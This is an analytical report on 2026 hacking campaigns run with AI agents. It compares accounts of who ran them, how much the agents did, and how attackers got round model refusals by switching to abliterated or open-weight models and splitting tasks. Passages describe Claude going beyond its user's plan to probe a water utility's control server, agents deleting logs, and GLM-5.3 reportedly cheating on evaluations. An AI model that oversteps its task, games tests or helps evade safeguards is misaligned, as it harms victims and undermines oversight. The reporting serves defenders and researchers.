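It isn't clear who sold the information. The Bureau alleges that the three hackers sold notices of cardiac arrests and other dispatch information to funeral businesses. The police describe the funeral operator as working with the hackers. 詹's account for the public broadcaster could mean that the operator used the information himself and also passed it on to other firms. None of the three accounts includes a price or the number of firms that bought the information.

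The funeral operator allegedly listened to dispatches by radio as well as getting stolen data from the hackers, so his arriving first at a death doesn't show that BOSSAI tipped him off.

The police allege real-time access. This is compatible with Acronis' finding that the Taipei records did not track ambulances live, because anyone who could read new case records as they appeared would still have had a live list of emergencies. Once there was a way in, an ordinary program could have kept fetching the records without an AI agent.

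Some of the families may have paid their unwanted visitor within hours of a death, believing the government had sent him. Taoyuan's civil affairs bureau says it will penalize unlicensed operators under the funeral services law. It also warned that legitimate firms don't ask families to book funeral facilities as if the families were making the arrangements themselves.

### The accounts side by side

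| | Acronis | Taiwanese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| People | One operator | Three suspected hackers |
| Place | Hualien City | Homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan |
| Period | 12 days of observation in autumn | Attacks from April |
| Fire-service data taken | Taipei's 119 dispatch records | Data from the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department |
| National Fire Agency | Login guessing, no confirmed access | Successful intrusion |
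| Purpose | Unclear, presumably money | Selling ambulance data to funeral businesses |

The accounts almost certainly concern the same system. The shared name is weak evidence of this, because the Bureau spoke 12 days after Acronis had published it and could have taken it from there. The shared location, Hualien, is stronger evidence. Acronis named only the city, which has about 100,000 people. That isn't enough to locate a suspect, so investigators must have had leads of their own.

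The fields in the stolen data also match, but this is weak evidence because nearly any dispatch system would record the time, place and type of a call.

The inquiries may differ on which cities lost data because they began differently. Prosecutors looking for the source of one Taoyuan businessman's tips would naturally find a breach in Taoyuan. They had less reason to look into Taipei, and none to look into Thai universities. Acronis could see whatever the server held, but a breach carried out from another machine might not have appeared there.

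The National Fire Agency's part in the case is harder to explain. If Taoyuan's fire department runs the dispatch system that the agency developed, a single breach could look like two in a news report. BOSSAI's agents were also guessing logins at the agency's portal, which is odd if their operator had been inside its systems since April. He may have lost his earlier access. If Taoyuan's fire department tightened its connections before or during Acronis' observation, the guessing could have been an attempt to get back in. It is also possible that someone else had the access and the operator didn't.

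### One builder with partners

One of the three may have built and run BOSSAI while the others dealt with the funeral trade. That would explain why Acronis saw a single operator and no clear goal, and why the Bureau found three suspects. The range of targets also fits. Targets such as Mexican phone directories and gambling sites look like the choices of someone who enjoyed seeing what the agents could reach, with funeral tips as one way to earn money from them.

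Prosecutors may have released one alleged hacker on bail because they consider his role smaller, or because he cooperated or seemed unlikely to flee.

Police described all three men as having a background in information technology and breaking into the systems together, which counts against this explanation. People who only handled sales wouldn't need that background. The work also didn't obviously require a separate sales team, since the funeral operator was himself in the trade, and in the 2025 Kaohsiung dispatch case one former ambulance driver allegedly both broke in and supplied the firms.

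### Several people sharing the system

According to the Bureau, the three set up BOSSAI together. *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團* (羅, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, likewise describes a hacker group, whose name for itself begins with "boss". A group could easily have used BOSSAI, because its servers were on the internet and its operator gave tasks through WeChat and LINE. Anyone with the right account could have done the same from another city. The twelve agents' roles may overlap because different people each set up their own, though one hobbyist trying out several harnesses would produce the same overlap.

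Acronis, however, has high confidence that BOSSAI was the work of one person, and its researchers had access to the agents' conversations. Three people sharing a system for months would probably have left some sign of it among 90,000 files, but they may have taken turns, with only one of them active in the autumn. A group name isn't strong evidence of several people, because one person can trade under a name that sounds like a gang.

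### A server that showed only part of the activity

If the authorities are right about Taoyuan, Acronis missed something. The operator had other rented servers, and Acronis observed 12 days of a campaign that had allegedly been running for about seven months.

The timing fits as well. Police arrested the funeral operator on 2 September, and Acronis said on 4 November that it had identified the campaign "in recent weeks". If he was the main customer, the researchers probably found the campaign after the funeral sales had slowed or stopped. They would then have seen the system doing less work on the funeral trade and more on foreign universities. BOSSAI kept running after the arrest, which suggests that its operator had other buyers or aims, or didn't know about the arrest.

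A partial view explains the missing breaches and customers but doesn't establish how many people were involved, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations. The most likely combination is that one person did most of the technical work visible to Acronis, while the others contributed through messages, meetings or machines that the researchers never saw. The sharing explanation remains possible, mainly because the authorities have seized the suspects' devices and may know things they haven't published.

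### The evidence that could settle it

Login records would help most. If they show two people in different cities using the server at the same time, BOSSAI had more than one operator. If every login came from one suspect's computer, and the other suspects' phones held only conversations about funeral customers, the explanation that one person built BOSSAI and worked with partners would be nearly proved. Investigators can also search the seized phones for the WeChat and LINE accounts used to give the agents their tasks, which could identify who was in charge.

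Tracing who paid for the rented servers and who received the funeral businesses' payments could also help show whether BOSSAI was one person's work. An equal split of the money would suggest equal partners, while a small regular fee to one person might suggest hired help.

Investigators could test whether Acronis saw only part of the activity by comparing the intruders' addresses in the fire services' logs with the machines Acronis identified. If the break-in at the National Fire Agency came from a machine the researchers never examined, their finding of no confirmed access would be true only of the server they had, not of the whole campaign.

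The public statements don't specify what each of the three suspects allegedly did, but an indictment should. Radar Digital notes that Acronis' findings don't prove the three men took part in every attack linked to BOSSAI, and the authorities haven't said who was responsible for each attack. The case in Taoyuan concerns ambulance data, so even a conviction might not establish who attacked the Thai universities or the Taiwanese lender.

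### Does "lone attacker" still fit?

The answer depends on whether "lone" describes the hacking or the whole crime. If one man ran the agents and others sold the results, only the hacking was done alone. BOSSAI would still show how far one person can extend an attack, because the sellers would not have helped with the break-ins. If three people shared the hacking, BOSSAI would be evidence about a small team, and the roughly ten organizations where agents accessed systems or collected data would come to about three per person.

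The length of the campaign matters even more than the number of people. If the agents picked all 489 potential targets in Thailand during the 12 days that Acronis watched, they averaged about 41 a day, but if they had been collecting them since April, the average was only about two. Mistaking seven months of work for 12 days would overstate each person's reach almost eighteenfold, compared with threefold for counting three attackers as one.

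## Which other 2026 campaigns were attributed to individuals using AI agents?

Investigators have linked at least five other campaigns active in 2026 to one person or a small group working with AI. The number of people behind most of them is as uncertain as it is for BOSSAI, and in two it isn't clear whether the attacker used agents or only asked a model for code and advice. The agents in the July attack on Taiwan's government worked together, unlike BOSSAI's, but no one has published how many people ran that attack.

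### More than 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices, made by the US company Fortinet, filter the traffic between an organization's network and the internet and often let staff log in from home. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which Amazon's threat intelligence team published on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

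Amazon describes the attacker as "likely a financially motivated individual or small group", which leaves open whether one person ran the campaign. A Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, *Hacker uses Anthropic's AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), is about a different case but mentions the firewalls in passing and describes the attackers as a small group.

The evidence for a small team is indirect. Amazon's researchers found a publicly accessible server holding the attacker's plans, victims' data and many custom programs. The code had typical signs of AI authorship, such as comments that only repeated the name of the function below them, so the amount of software doesn't suggest a well-funded team of developers, as it normally would. The code also failed on unusual input, and the attacker's notes showed modest technical ability. This is good evidence against a large,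 skilled team, but it doesn't show whether the attacker was one person or a few.

The attacker used automated scans to find firewalls whose management page was open to the whole internet, then used a program to try common passwords. The attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software. The owners hadn't required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A firewall's configuration file holds passwords and a description of the internal network, so someone who gets into the device may be able to reach the machines behind it. At several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack.

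Amazon found that the attacker used at least two commercial models but doesn't name them. An unsigned repost, also titled *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, names DeepSeek and Claude, apparently drawing on another source. One model wrote most of the tools and plans. The attacker consulted the other when stuck inside a particular network, and once gave it a victim's full internal layout, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into more systems.

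AWS describes models that produced plans, programs and commands, and a person who struggled when conditions differed from the plan. The attacker couldn't work out why an attempt had failed, whereas an agent would have read the error message and tried something else. Much of the campaign therefore wasn't agent work, and it is better evidence of what a mediocre hacker can do with AI-written code than of what agents can do.

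The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the easiest attacks. The attacker's notes list services that the owners had already repaired and connections they had closed, and the final assessment of one victim was that its important systems were well protected. The attacker usually moved on to an easier organization. Amazon doesn't estimate how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate can't be calculated.

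The device count also doesn't show how many organizations were breached. Some of the 600 devices formed clusters that seemed to belong to a single large organization or to a managed service provider (a company that runs networks for its clients). A firm with 20 breached firewalls adds 20 to the total but is only one victim. The total could also understate the number of victims if a provider's firewall led to several clients.

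### The operator called knaithe

The evidence for a single person is stronger in a case that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 July. The operator used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 places this person in Zhuhai, in southern China, based largely on activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. There, the operator maintained a program that collected news of serious software flaws from 17 sources, used a model to pick out the exploitable ones and sent alerts by Telegram. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* calls the operator an individual. The personal coding project and single home directory full of tools look like the work of one enthusiast, although several people can share an alias.

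This operator did use an agent, built from the open-source harness Hermes Agent and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The operator sent it tasks through Telegram, much as BOSSAI's operator used WeChat and LINE. The operator's machine also had Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, with several Chinese models configured. Claude Code's history contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests.

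Unit 42 recovered the record of a session on 7 May in which the operator set an initial task and, as far as the record shows, gave no further instructions. The agent went through these steps:

- It began with a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, listed 84 systems running the tool and identified one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed a setting that this system didn't have.
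- It dropped the tool as a poor prospect, checked how widely people used ten families of software and searched for recently published attack code. It settled on a program for automating office workflows, partly because the attack code for it was popular on GitHub.
- A search found 25,209 systems in China running that program. The agent sampled about 100, checked about 40 and found three vulnerable versions. The most promising one had three web forms, but the attack needed a form that worked without a login, and all three required one.
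- It scanned more than 50 other systems and found no suitable form. The record ends there, without a break-in.

The agent seems to have been further from success than Unit 42 suggests. Unit 42 considers the failure narrow because only the targets' settings prevented a break-in, but both flaws work only on systems set up in a particular way, so finding such a system is a large part of the job. The agent noticed the login requirement when it went back to the attack code, after it had chosen the program and searched for victims. A careful person would probably have read the requirements first. Still, the agent worked out why each attempt had failed and changed its plan, which the attacker behind the firewall campaign often couldn't do.

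The researchers also estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes, but that number of hours seems too high. An ordinary scanner can check the versions of 40 systems in minutes too. The agent's contribution was reading about flaws, comparing them and choosing one, which would hardly take a specialist that long.

The operator, knaithe, had more success with conventional, manual methods, taking data from three organizations through a flaw that leaked the memory of a remote-access device and running commands on 11 servers that hosted programming notebooks. Attacks on nine web servers and three remote-access systems had no confirmed result. The operator was most persistent against a Malaysian government body, attacking it over several days and hiding the source of the later attempts.

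Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets in total. This figure combines the agent's targets with the operator's, so it can't be used to work out how much worse the agent did. It is also incomplete, because the operator deleted a file listing further targets before the researchers could read it. The successful attacks may not have been done entirely by hand, either. Codex had full access to the folders where the operator developed attack code, and its chat records don't survive, so a model may have helped write the tools used in those attacks.

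The agent exposed the operation when, in response to a Telegram command, it started a file server from the operator's home directory instead of an isolated folder. This made the attack programs, target lists and session records available to anyone who found the server. In the BOSSAI case, the operator seems to have made that mistake.

### The Mexican government agencies

The largest reported theft was in Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, announced it in February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which draws on that report, the attackers took:

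- 195 million identities and tax records
- 15.5 million vehicle registration records
- 3.6 million records of property owners
- another 2.28 million property records

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the tax figure must include more than living individuals, perhaps companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates. Each record may also contain less than "detailed tax records" suggests. ThePrint reported that the attacker took 150 gigabytes in total. Unless the files were compressed, the tax records would average less than 800 bytes each, or a few lines of text, even if they made up all of the stolen data.

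The reported number of victims has changed over time. In February, Gambit counted ten government agencies and a financial institution, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. By April the figure was nine agencies. Trend Micro, a security company that had been tracking the same campaign, counts six government entities between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 in *Vibe Hacking*. The counts of six and nine are compatible because Gambit's period runs to mid-February.

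Several of the supposed victims disagree. Mexico's tax authority told Bloomberg that its access logs showed no evidence of a breach. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but Dragos' *AI in the Breach* dates the break-in there to January 2026, so the utility's statement isn't really a denial.

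Dragos, which specializes in the security of industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from the attack on the utility and found that the attacker had deeply compromised the utility's office network. Gambit supplied the files, so both companies were analyzing the same evidence. Trend Micro found an exposed server that the attacker used to control the operation and that contained conversations with the AI agent. It matched the server to the campaign Gambit had reported.

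There is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened. It is less certain that every agency on the list lost data, because all three companies worked mainly from the attacker's files. An agency's clean logs don't rule out a theft, since the attacker had asked Claude to delete logs.

The claim that a lone hacker carried out the attack comes mostly from early news coverage. Bloomberg wrote of "a hacker" and an "unknown Claude user", although Gambit had not attributed the attack to anyone. After the full report came out, Live Science described a small group of individuals. Trend Micro says the attacker could have been a Spanish-speaking individual or group, and Dragos does not identify the adversary. None of these accounts contains evidence, such as a traced login or a named account holder, that the attacker was one person.

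The attacker used two commercial models. Claude, running in the harness Claude Code, wrote and ran attack programs on the victims' systems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyzed the data these programs returned and produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude. BOSSAI's operator also moved reports between models, but in this campaign a program of more than 17,000 lines sent the data to GPT-4.1.

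Over the campaign, a little more than 1,000 human prompts led to more than 5,000 commands. Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude, but Claude's share of the work of breaking in could be different. Getting into a network may take one crucial step and searching it hundreds of routine ones, and a count of activity gives them all the same weight. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit found that the attackers had compromised several victims by manual methods.

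Trend Micro's researchers also saw the attacker interrupt and correct the agent when it went off course after taking over. The agent kept notes on each victim in a separate folder so it could resume unfinished tasks. BOSSAI's reusable instructions served a similar purpose. By supervising more closely, this attacker may have caught mistakes that BOSSAI's agents carried forward, though the two campaigns also used very different models.

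Claude sometimes went further than its user had planned. At the water utility, it found a server connecting the office network to the systems that monitor and control the water supply. No one had told it to look for industrial equipment, but it recognized the server's importance, studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. Trend Micro describes other failures in which the agent got into a network but found no way to spread because the victim had configured its systems well.

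The same Trend Micro report covers a separate campaign against financial organizations in Brazil, which the company identified in April 2026. The attacker's tools closely resembled those used in Mexico, but the attacker worked in Portuguese. The researchers couldn't identify the AI model and, again, couldn't tell whether the attacker was an individual or a group.

### Arrests in Kaohsiung and Seoul

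Police in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, traced a person selling personal data from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Thailand on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software. *AI淪為駭客最強助手！高市警刑大破獲駭客利用自動化工具竊取個資犯罪* (宋, 2026) reports that police searched a home in the city's Fengshan district in October 2026 and seized computers, storage devices and network equipment. They referred the 38-year-old suspect to prosecutors for computer offenses, but no court has convicted him.

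In *靠AI寫程式竊23萬筆個資轉賣 高雄警逮1嫌估不法所得逾270萬*, 徐 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster that police accuse him of stealing more than 230,000 personal records from private and public websites and selling them to foreign customers. The price was about NT$6 a record, and the proceeds came to more than NT$2.7 million. Selling 230,000 records once at that price would bring in only NT$1.4 million, so he must have sold many of them twice or charged some customers more. The police valued his equipment at more than NT$3 million. If he bought it for this purpose, the proceeds hadn't yet covered its cost.

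徐 describes the equipment as one man's tools, and neither report mentions an accomplice. This is stronger evidence of a single attacker than files on a server, though police say little about whether they looked for others.

The evidence for AI's role in the case is much weaker. Police say that the suspect had no background in computer engineering, and that he learned programming and network setup with AI and built an automated system that attacked poorly protected websites. They don't name a model or say that one ran the attacks. Once written, a conventional program can try the same flaw on thousands of websites without AI. Calling this an agent case would therefore go beyond what the police have alleged.

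A South Korean case has clearer evidence of AI agents but involved more people. On 26 October, Seoul police announced they had broken up a ring of seven suspects who allegedly stole 8.2 million records from about 90 organizations. The reports describe only one of the seven, a 32-year-old man, as a hacker. 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the break-ins ran from September 2025 to October 2026 and affected hospitals, universities, private tutoring schools and golf courses. One funeral services company lost 1.22 million records.

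The alleged hacker first used a conventional scanner to find weak websites. At the end of August 2026 he added an AI coding agent and Artex, an autonomous penetration-testing system. Police say he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days. If he broke into about 90 organizations in total, roughly 30 of those break-ins happened in the preceding year, and his pace rose from one every 12 days to more than one a day.

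This is the only case here that allows a comparison of the same attacker before and after adopting agents. The comparison isn't controlled, since he may have spent part of the earlier year finding weak sites that he only attacked later. The reports also don't specify which parts of the work Artex did, which model it used or how many attempts failed.

He wasn't a beginner either. From 2019 to 2022 he carried out simulated attacks at a security company, though he had studied arts and sports and told investigators that he learned hacking from videos and blogs. Seoul police concluded that one hacker with AI had done what used to take an organization. That may be true of the break-ins, but the alleged crime also included extortion. The group demanded a combined 360 million won from 38 victims, or about 9.5 million won each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered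 data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The other six members' roles are unclear from the accounts. If they handled the victims and the money, this may be another case of one hacker with partners, as BOSSAI may have been.

### How autonomous was the July attack on Taiwan?

The July attack on Taiwan's government used a more capable system of agents than any of these campaigns, but there is far less evidence about the people behind it. Dream, which discovered the attack, recovered an archive of nearly 1,400 files. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the campaign lasted from 1 to 4 July, in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents ran on two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, the harness knaithe also used.

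The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked the passwords of 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. SC Media quotes Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, as saying that an interface that required no login revealed employees' names and usernames, and that many of the passwords were predictable variations on employee identifiers. BOSSAI's agents also found ordinary weaknesses of this kind.

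The agents scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies for weaknesses, according to a passage from Dream's post quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Reuters also reports a scan of the nuclear agency. On the scale used above for BOSSAI's targets, these organizations were scanned, with no reported access. Some accounts make the attack sound broader than it was, such as Tenable's, which says the operation reached these organizations.

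The system was better than BOSSAI at checking its own work. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that it discarded seven false findings, including a supposed SQL injection flaw. The number of false findings it missed is unknown. SecureWorld also reports that the system predicted a 99% chance of success for its best line of attack, which then worked on 98.8% of accounts. That percentage matches 84 out of 85, so it probably describes accounts whose passwords the agents had already cracked. If so, it doesn't measure how often their password guesses worked.

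Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and said the attackers' framework could adapt during the operation without human intervention. In "learning cycles", the framework searched for new techniques suited to the target and used them in the next wave. Some coverage, including SecureWorld's headline, went further and called the attack fully autonomous.

Surace rejects that description. He points out that humans selected the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework, and that the agents had considerable freedom only within that mission. But he also uses the term "near-autonomous", so he disagrees more with the headlines than with Dream. Dream acknowledges that people have to adjust such a system carefully for it to work at this level. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd says an agent can map 21 systems but can't determine which of them matters to the organization.

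Taiwan's digital ministry disagrees more substantially. According to a summary in a Taipei Times (2026) editorial, the ministry described the attack as a hybrid of manual operations, conventional hacking and AI agents. In that account people took part in the attack itself, whereas in Surace's they could have done all their work before the first wave.

Both sides have incomplete evidence. Dream had the agents' workspace, which would record the agents' actions in detail but could miss a person working from another machine. The ministry's investigators could look at the affected networks, which should show traffic from every intruder, but it is often hard to tell whether a person or a program sent that traffic. Neither has published enough for others to check. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. According to Focus Taiwan, the ministry said it had determined the source, methods and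 scope of the attacks, but it did not disclose where they came from.

The two accounts are compatible if Dream described what the framework could do and the ministry described everything the attackers did. Operators may step in even when a framework can adapt without help. There is little support for calling the attack "fully autonomous". The safest reading is that agents did much of the work over the four days, but people chose the mission, built the system, and did an unknown amount of the hacking themselves.

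The number of people involved is even less certain. Tenable refers to a suspected China-linked "operator", and OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* refers to a Chinese-language operator, but security writers often use the singular for a group. OODA Loop also notes that Dream did not attribute the attack to a specific actor or group. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that one operator can "potentially orchestrate the equivalent of an entire offensive team". The July attack can't confirm that, because either one person or a government unit may have run its eight agents.

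### The campaigns side by side

| Campaign and period | People behind it | AI used | Human's part | Attempted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI (12 days observed; attacks alleged from April) | One operator, or three suspects | Mostly abliterated models in several harnesses | Assigned tasks and pasted results between agents | Hundreds of organizations | Data or access at about 10 organizations |
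| FortiGate (39 days) | Individual or small group | At least two unnamed commercial models | Ran tools and followed AI-written plans | Unknown | More than 600 firewalls |
| knaithe (agent session on 7 May; full period unclear) | Probably one person | DeepSeek in Hermes Agent; other tools tested | Set the agent's task; attacked other targets by hand | More than 460 targets | Agent: no break-ins. By hand: data from 3 organizations, commands run on 11 servers |
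| Mexico (about 2.5 months) | Individual or small group | Claude in Claude Code; GPT-4.1 | Supervised the agent; made some break-ins manually | Unknown | 9 agencies, some of which dispute it |
| Kaohsiung (period unknown) | One suspect | Unnamed AI that helped write code | Built an automated attack system | Unknown | More than 230,000 records |
| South Korea (13 months, the last 44 days with agents) | Seven suspects, one alleged hacker | Unnamed coding agent; Artex | Unclear | Unknown | About 90 organizations, 60 of them with agents |
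| July attack on Taiwan (4 days) | Unknown | Open-source models in Hermes and OpenClaw | Chose targets and built the system; further manual work, according to the ministry | 21 systems mapped, others scanned | 85 accounts and more than 2,500 records |

The columns on people, AI and the human's part can be compared, although some entries come from police and others from files on a server. The cases range from a man who learned to program with a model's help to eight agents that revised their own plan of attack.

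The figures in the attempts column can't be compared across campaigns, and success rates calculated from them wouldn't mean much. Most of the campaigns have no figure, BOSSAI's is a vague count of organizations, and knaithe's combines an agent's targets with a human's.

The campaigns' results can be compared only where they are measured in the same unit. Four campaigns have a count of organizations: about 90 in South Korea, about ten for BOSSAI, nine in Mexico, and three for knaithe, all hacked by hand. But these counts cover different periods, and the South Korean figure includes the year before the hacker used agents.

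The number of firewalls, accounts or records breached can't be converted into a number of organizations. The July attack wasn't necessarily faster than the firewall campaign, even though it averaged about 21 accounts a day and the firewall campaign about 15 devices a day. Once the agents had a list of a government's employees, cracking another account was much easier than getting into another organization.

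## What did the models' refusals achieve?

The refusals slowed BOSSAI's operator and shifted the attacks to weaker models, but didn't prevent the break-ins. In the Mexican and firewall campaigns, commercial models gave other attackers much of the help that this operator couldn't get.

### Help with servers but not with attacks

Acronis found that commercial models helped build BOSSAI's infrastructure and were willing to "aid and abet" the operator in other ways. But they resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a vulnerability. Several repeatedly asked for proof that the work was legal, and refused when the operator didn't supply any. Chinese commercial models with open weights also refused, and lectured the operator on cyber law.

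Reyes writes that commercial models "mostly" refused, so one of them may have carried out a few attack tasks.

The models had little reason to refuse the infrastructure work. Someone setting up a system like BOSSAI might ask for help configuring a rented server, connecting a model to a messaging app and saving results in a database. A shop that wants to automate its customer service asks for the same things. A model can't tell from the request how the server will be used later, so if it refused, it would turn away many ordinary customers for every attacker it hindered.

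A request to find a way through a fire department's login page is easier to refuse because it names a target and a purpose. But a penetration tester with the department's permission could send the same request, and the request alone doesn't show whether the sender has it. Asking for proof is therefore sensible, although a model usually can't contact the department to verify it.

A developer can see an account's requests together. If an account sets up servers, then asks about scan results, then asks about a fire department's login page, the sequence looks much more suspicious than any one of those requests. But BOSSAI's operator divided the work between commercial and local models, so no developer could have seen all of it.

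Acronis notes that it isn't clear how the models would have reacted if the operator had generated a fake engagement letter. The case shows how commercial models treated someone who offered no proof of authorization, but it is poor evidence of how they would treat someone who forged it. A forged letter might have been of limited use, since no single client could plausibly authorize attacks on Taipei's ambulance records, a private lender and 45 Thai institutions. But a model given only one target at a time couldn't detect that problem.

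### What the switch cost the operator

The refusals left the operator with abliterated local models (models altered to remove refusals), which were weaker than the commercial models and short of computing power. No one can measure how much harm the refusals prevented, because no one has run the same attacks with the commercial models.

According to Reyes, besides the roughly ten organizations where the agents got data or access, they attacked about 15 others without a confirmed break-in. If those counts are right, the weaker models got data or access at about two in five of the organizations they actually attacked. That figure is rough, partly because the ten include phone directories that may not have required a break-in. Still, the altered models were clearly good enough for badly protected targets. A better model would have added little at the Taipei patient platform, which had no login.

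The refusals may have mattered more for the targets the agents hadn't reached yet. According to Reyes, the agents had scanned or queued targets in at least eight other countries but had not attacked them when the researchers looked. With faster and more accurate models, the operator might have attacked more of them before Acronis found the server.

The switch also had a downside for everyone else, because developers could no longer see the attacks. That doesn't justify a developer helping with a break-in. The commercial developers may still have records of the infrastructure requests, which could help investigators work out who built the system.

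### Campaigns in which commercial models helped

Commercial models haven't always refused. Claude did most of the remote hacking in the Mexican campaign, and commercial models wrote attack plans for the firewall campaign.

The effect of refusals is less clear in the knaithe case. The operator's agent ran on a DeepSeek model, while Western AI platforms refused offensive tasks, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor. The summary may overstate the refusals, since the operator had hardly used Claude Code.

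Timing could explain part of the difference. The Mexican and firewall campaigns began in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers may have strengthened their models' refusals before Acronis observed BOSSAI in the autumn. The other attackers may also have been more persistent. Separating these explanations would require testing the same requests on the same model versions.

### How far do open-weight models trail?

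If open-weight models stayed much weaker than commercial ones, refusals would remain a serious obstacle for attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the difference in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also put models inside simulated networks. One of these requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

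On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai then launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. US government evaluators estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months, according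 to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Estimated gap in cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months, from the release dates |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

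The last two estimates may be closer than they look. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the best open-weight model with the top models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from their publication date, 23 October, those top models date from late March or April, only four or five months before GLM-5.3's launch in August.

The kind of task seems to matter more than the method of counting. Anthropic tested how often models could write a working attack for a known browser flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

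GLM-5.3 did much worse at long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests weren't identical. The UK institute's results also showed a wider gap in simulated networks than on short tasks. BOSSAI's agents went wrong on long runs, so an attacker who depends on open-weight models may keep that disadvantage for longer.

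A four-month gap still doesn't give defenders long. If the gap stays between four and seven months, even the best commercial models of October 2026 will have an open-weight equal between February and May 2027. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, published by Epoch AI in November, Lee (2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. BOSSAI's agents got into systems with far simpler weaknesses.

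The gap between open-weight and commercial models may be narrower outside cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best commercial models on 3 December.

All of these estimates concern the strongest open-weight models, which are hard to run at home, so a lone attacker with modest equipment is further behind than the table suggests. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 160 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of five 32-gigabyte graphics cards and leave no room for the text the model is working on. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes about 14 gigabytes and fits on one card.

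### The supply of altered models

An attacker may not need an altered model. Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3, and it refused none of the tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

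This seems to conflict with Acronis' finding that Chinese models refused BOSSAI's operator. The operator may have used different models. Models may also respond differently to a simulated network in a test than to a request to attack a real fire department.

Copies of models altered to remove their refusals are easy to find. In July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The maker of one tool for removing refusals counts over 3,500 altered models made with it and 13 million downloads, according to an alert from the law firm Akerman.

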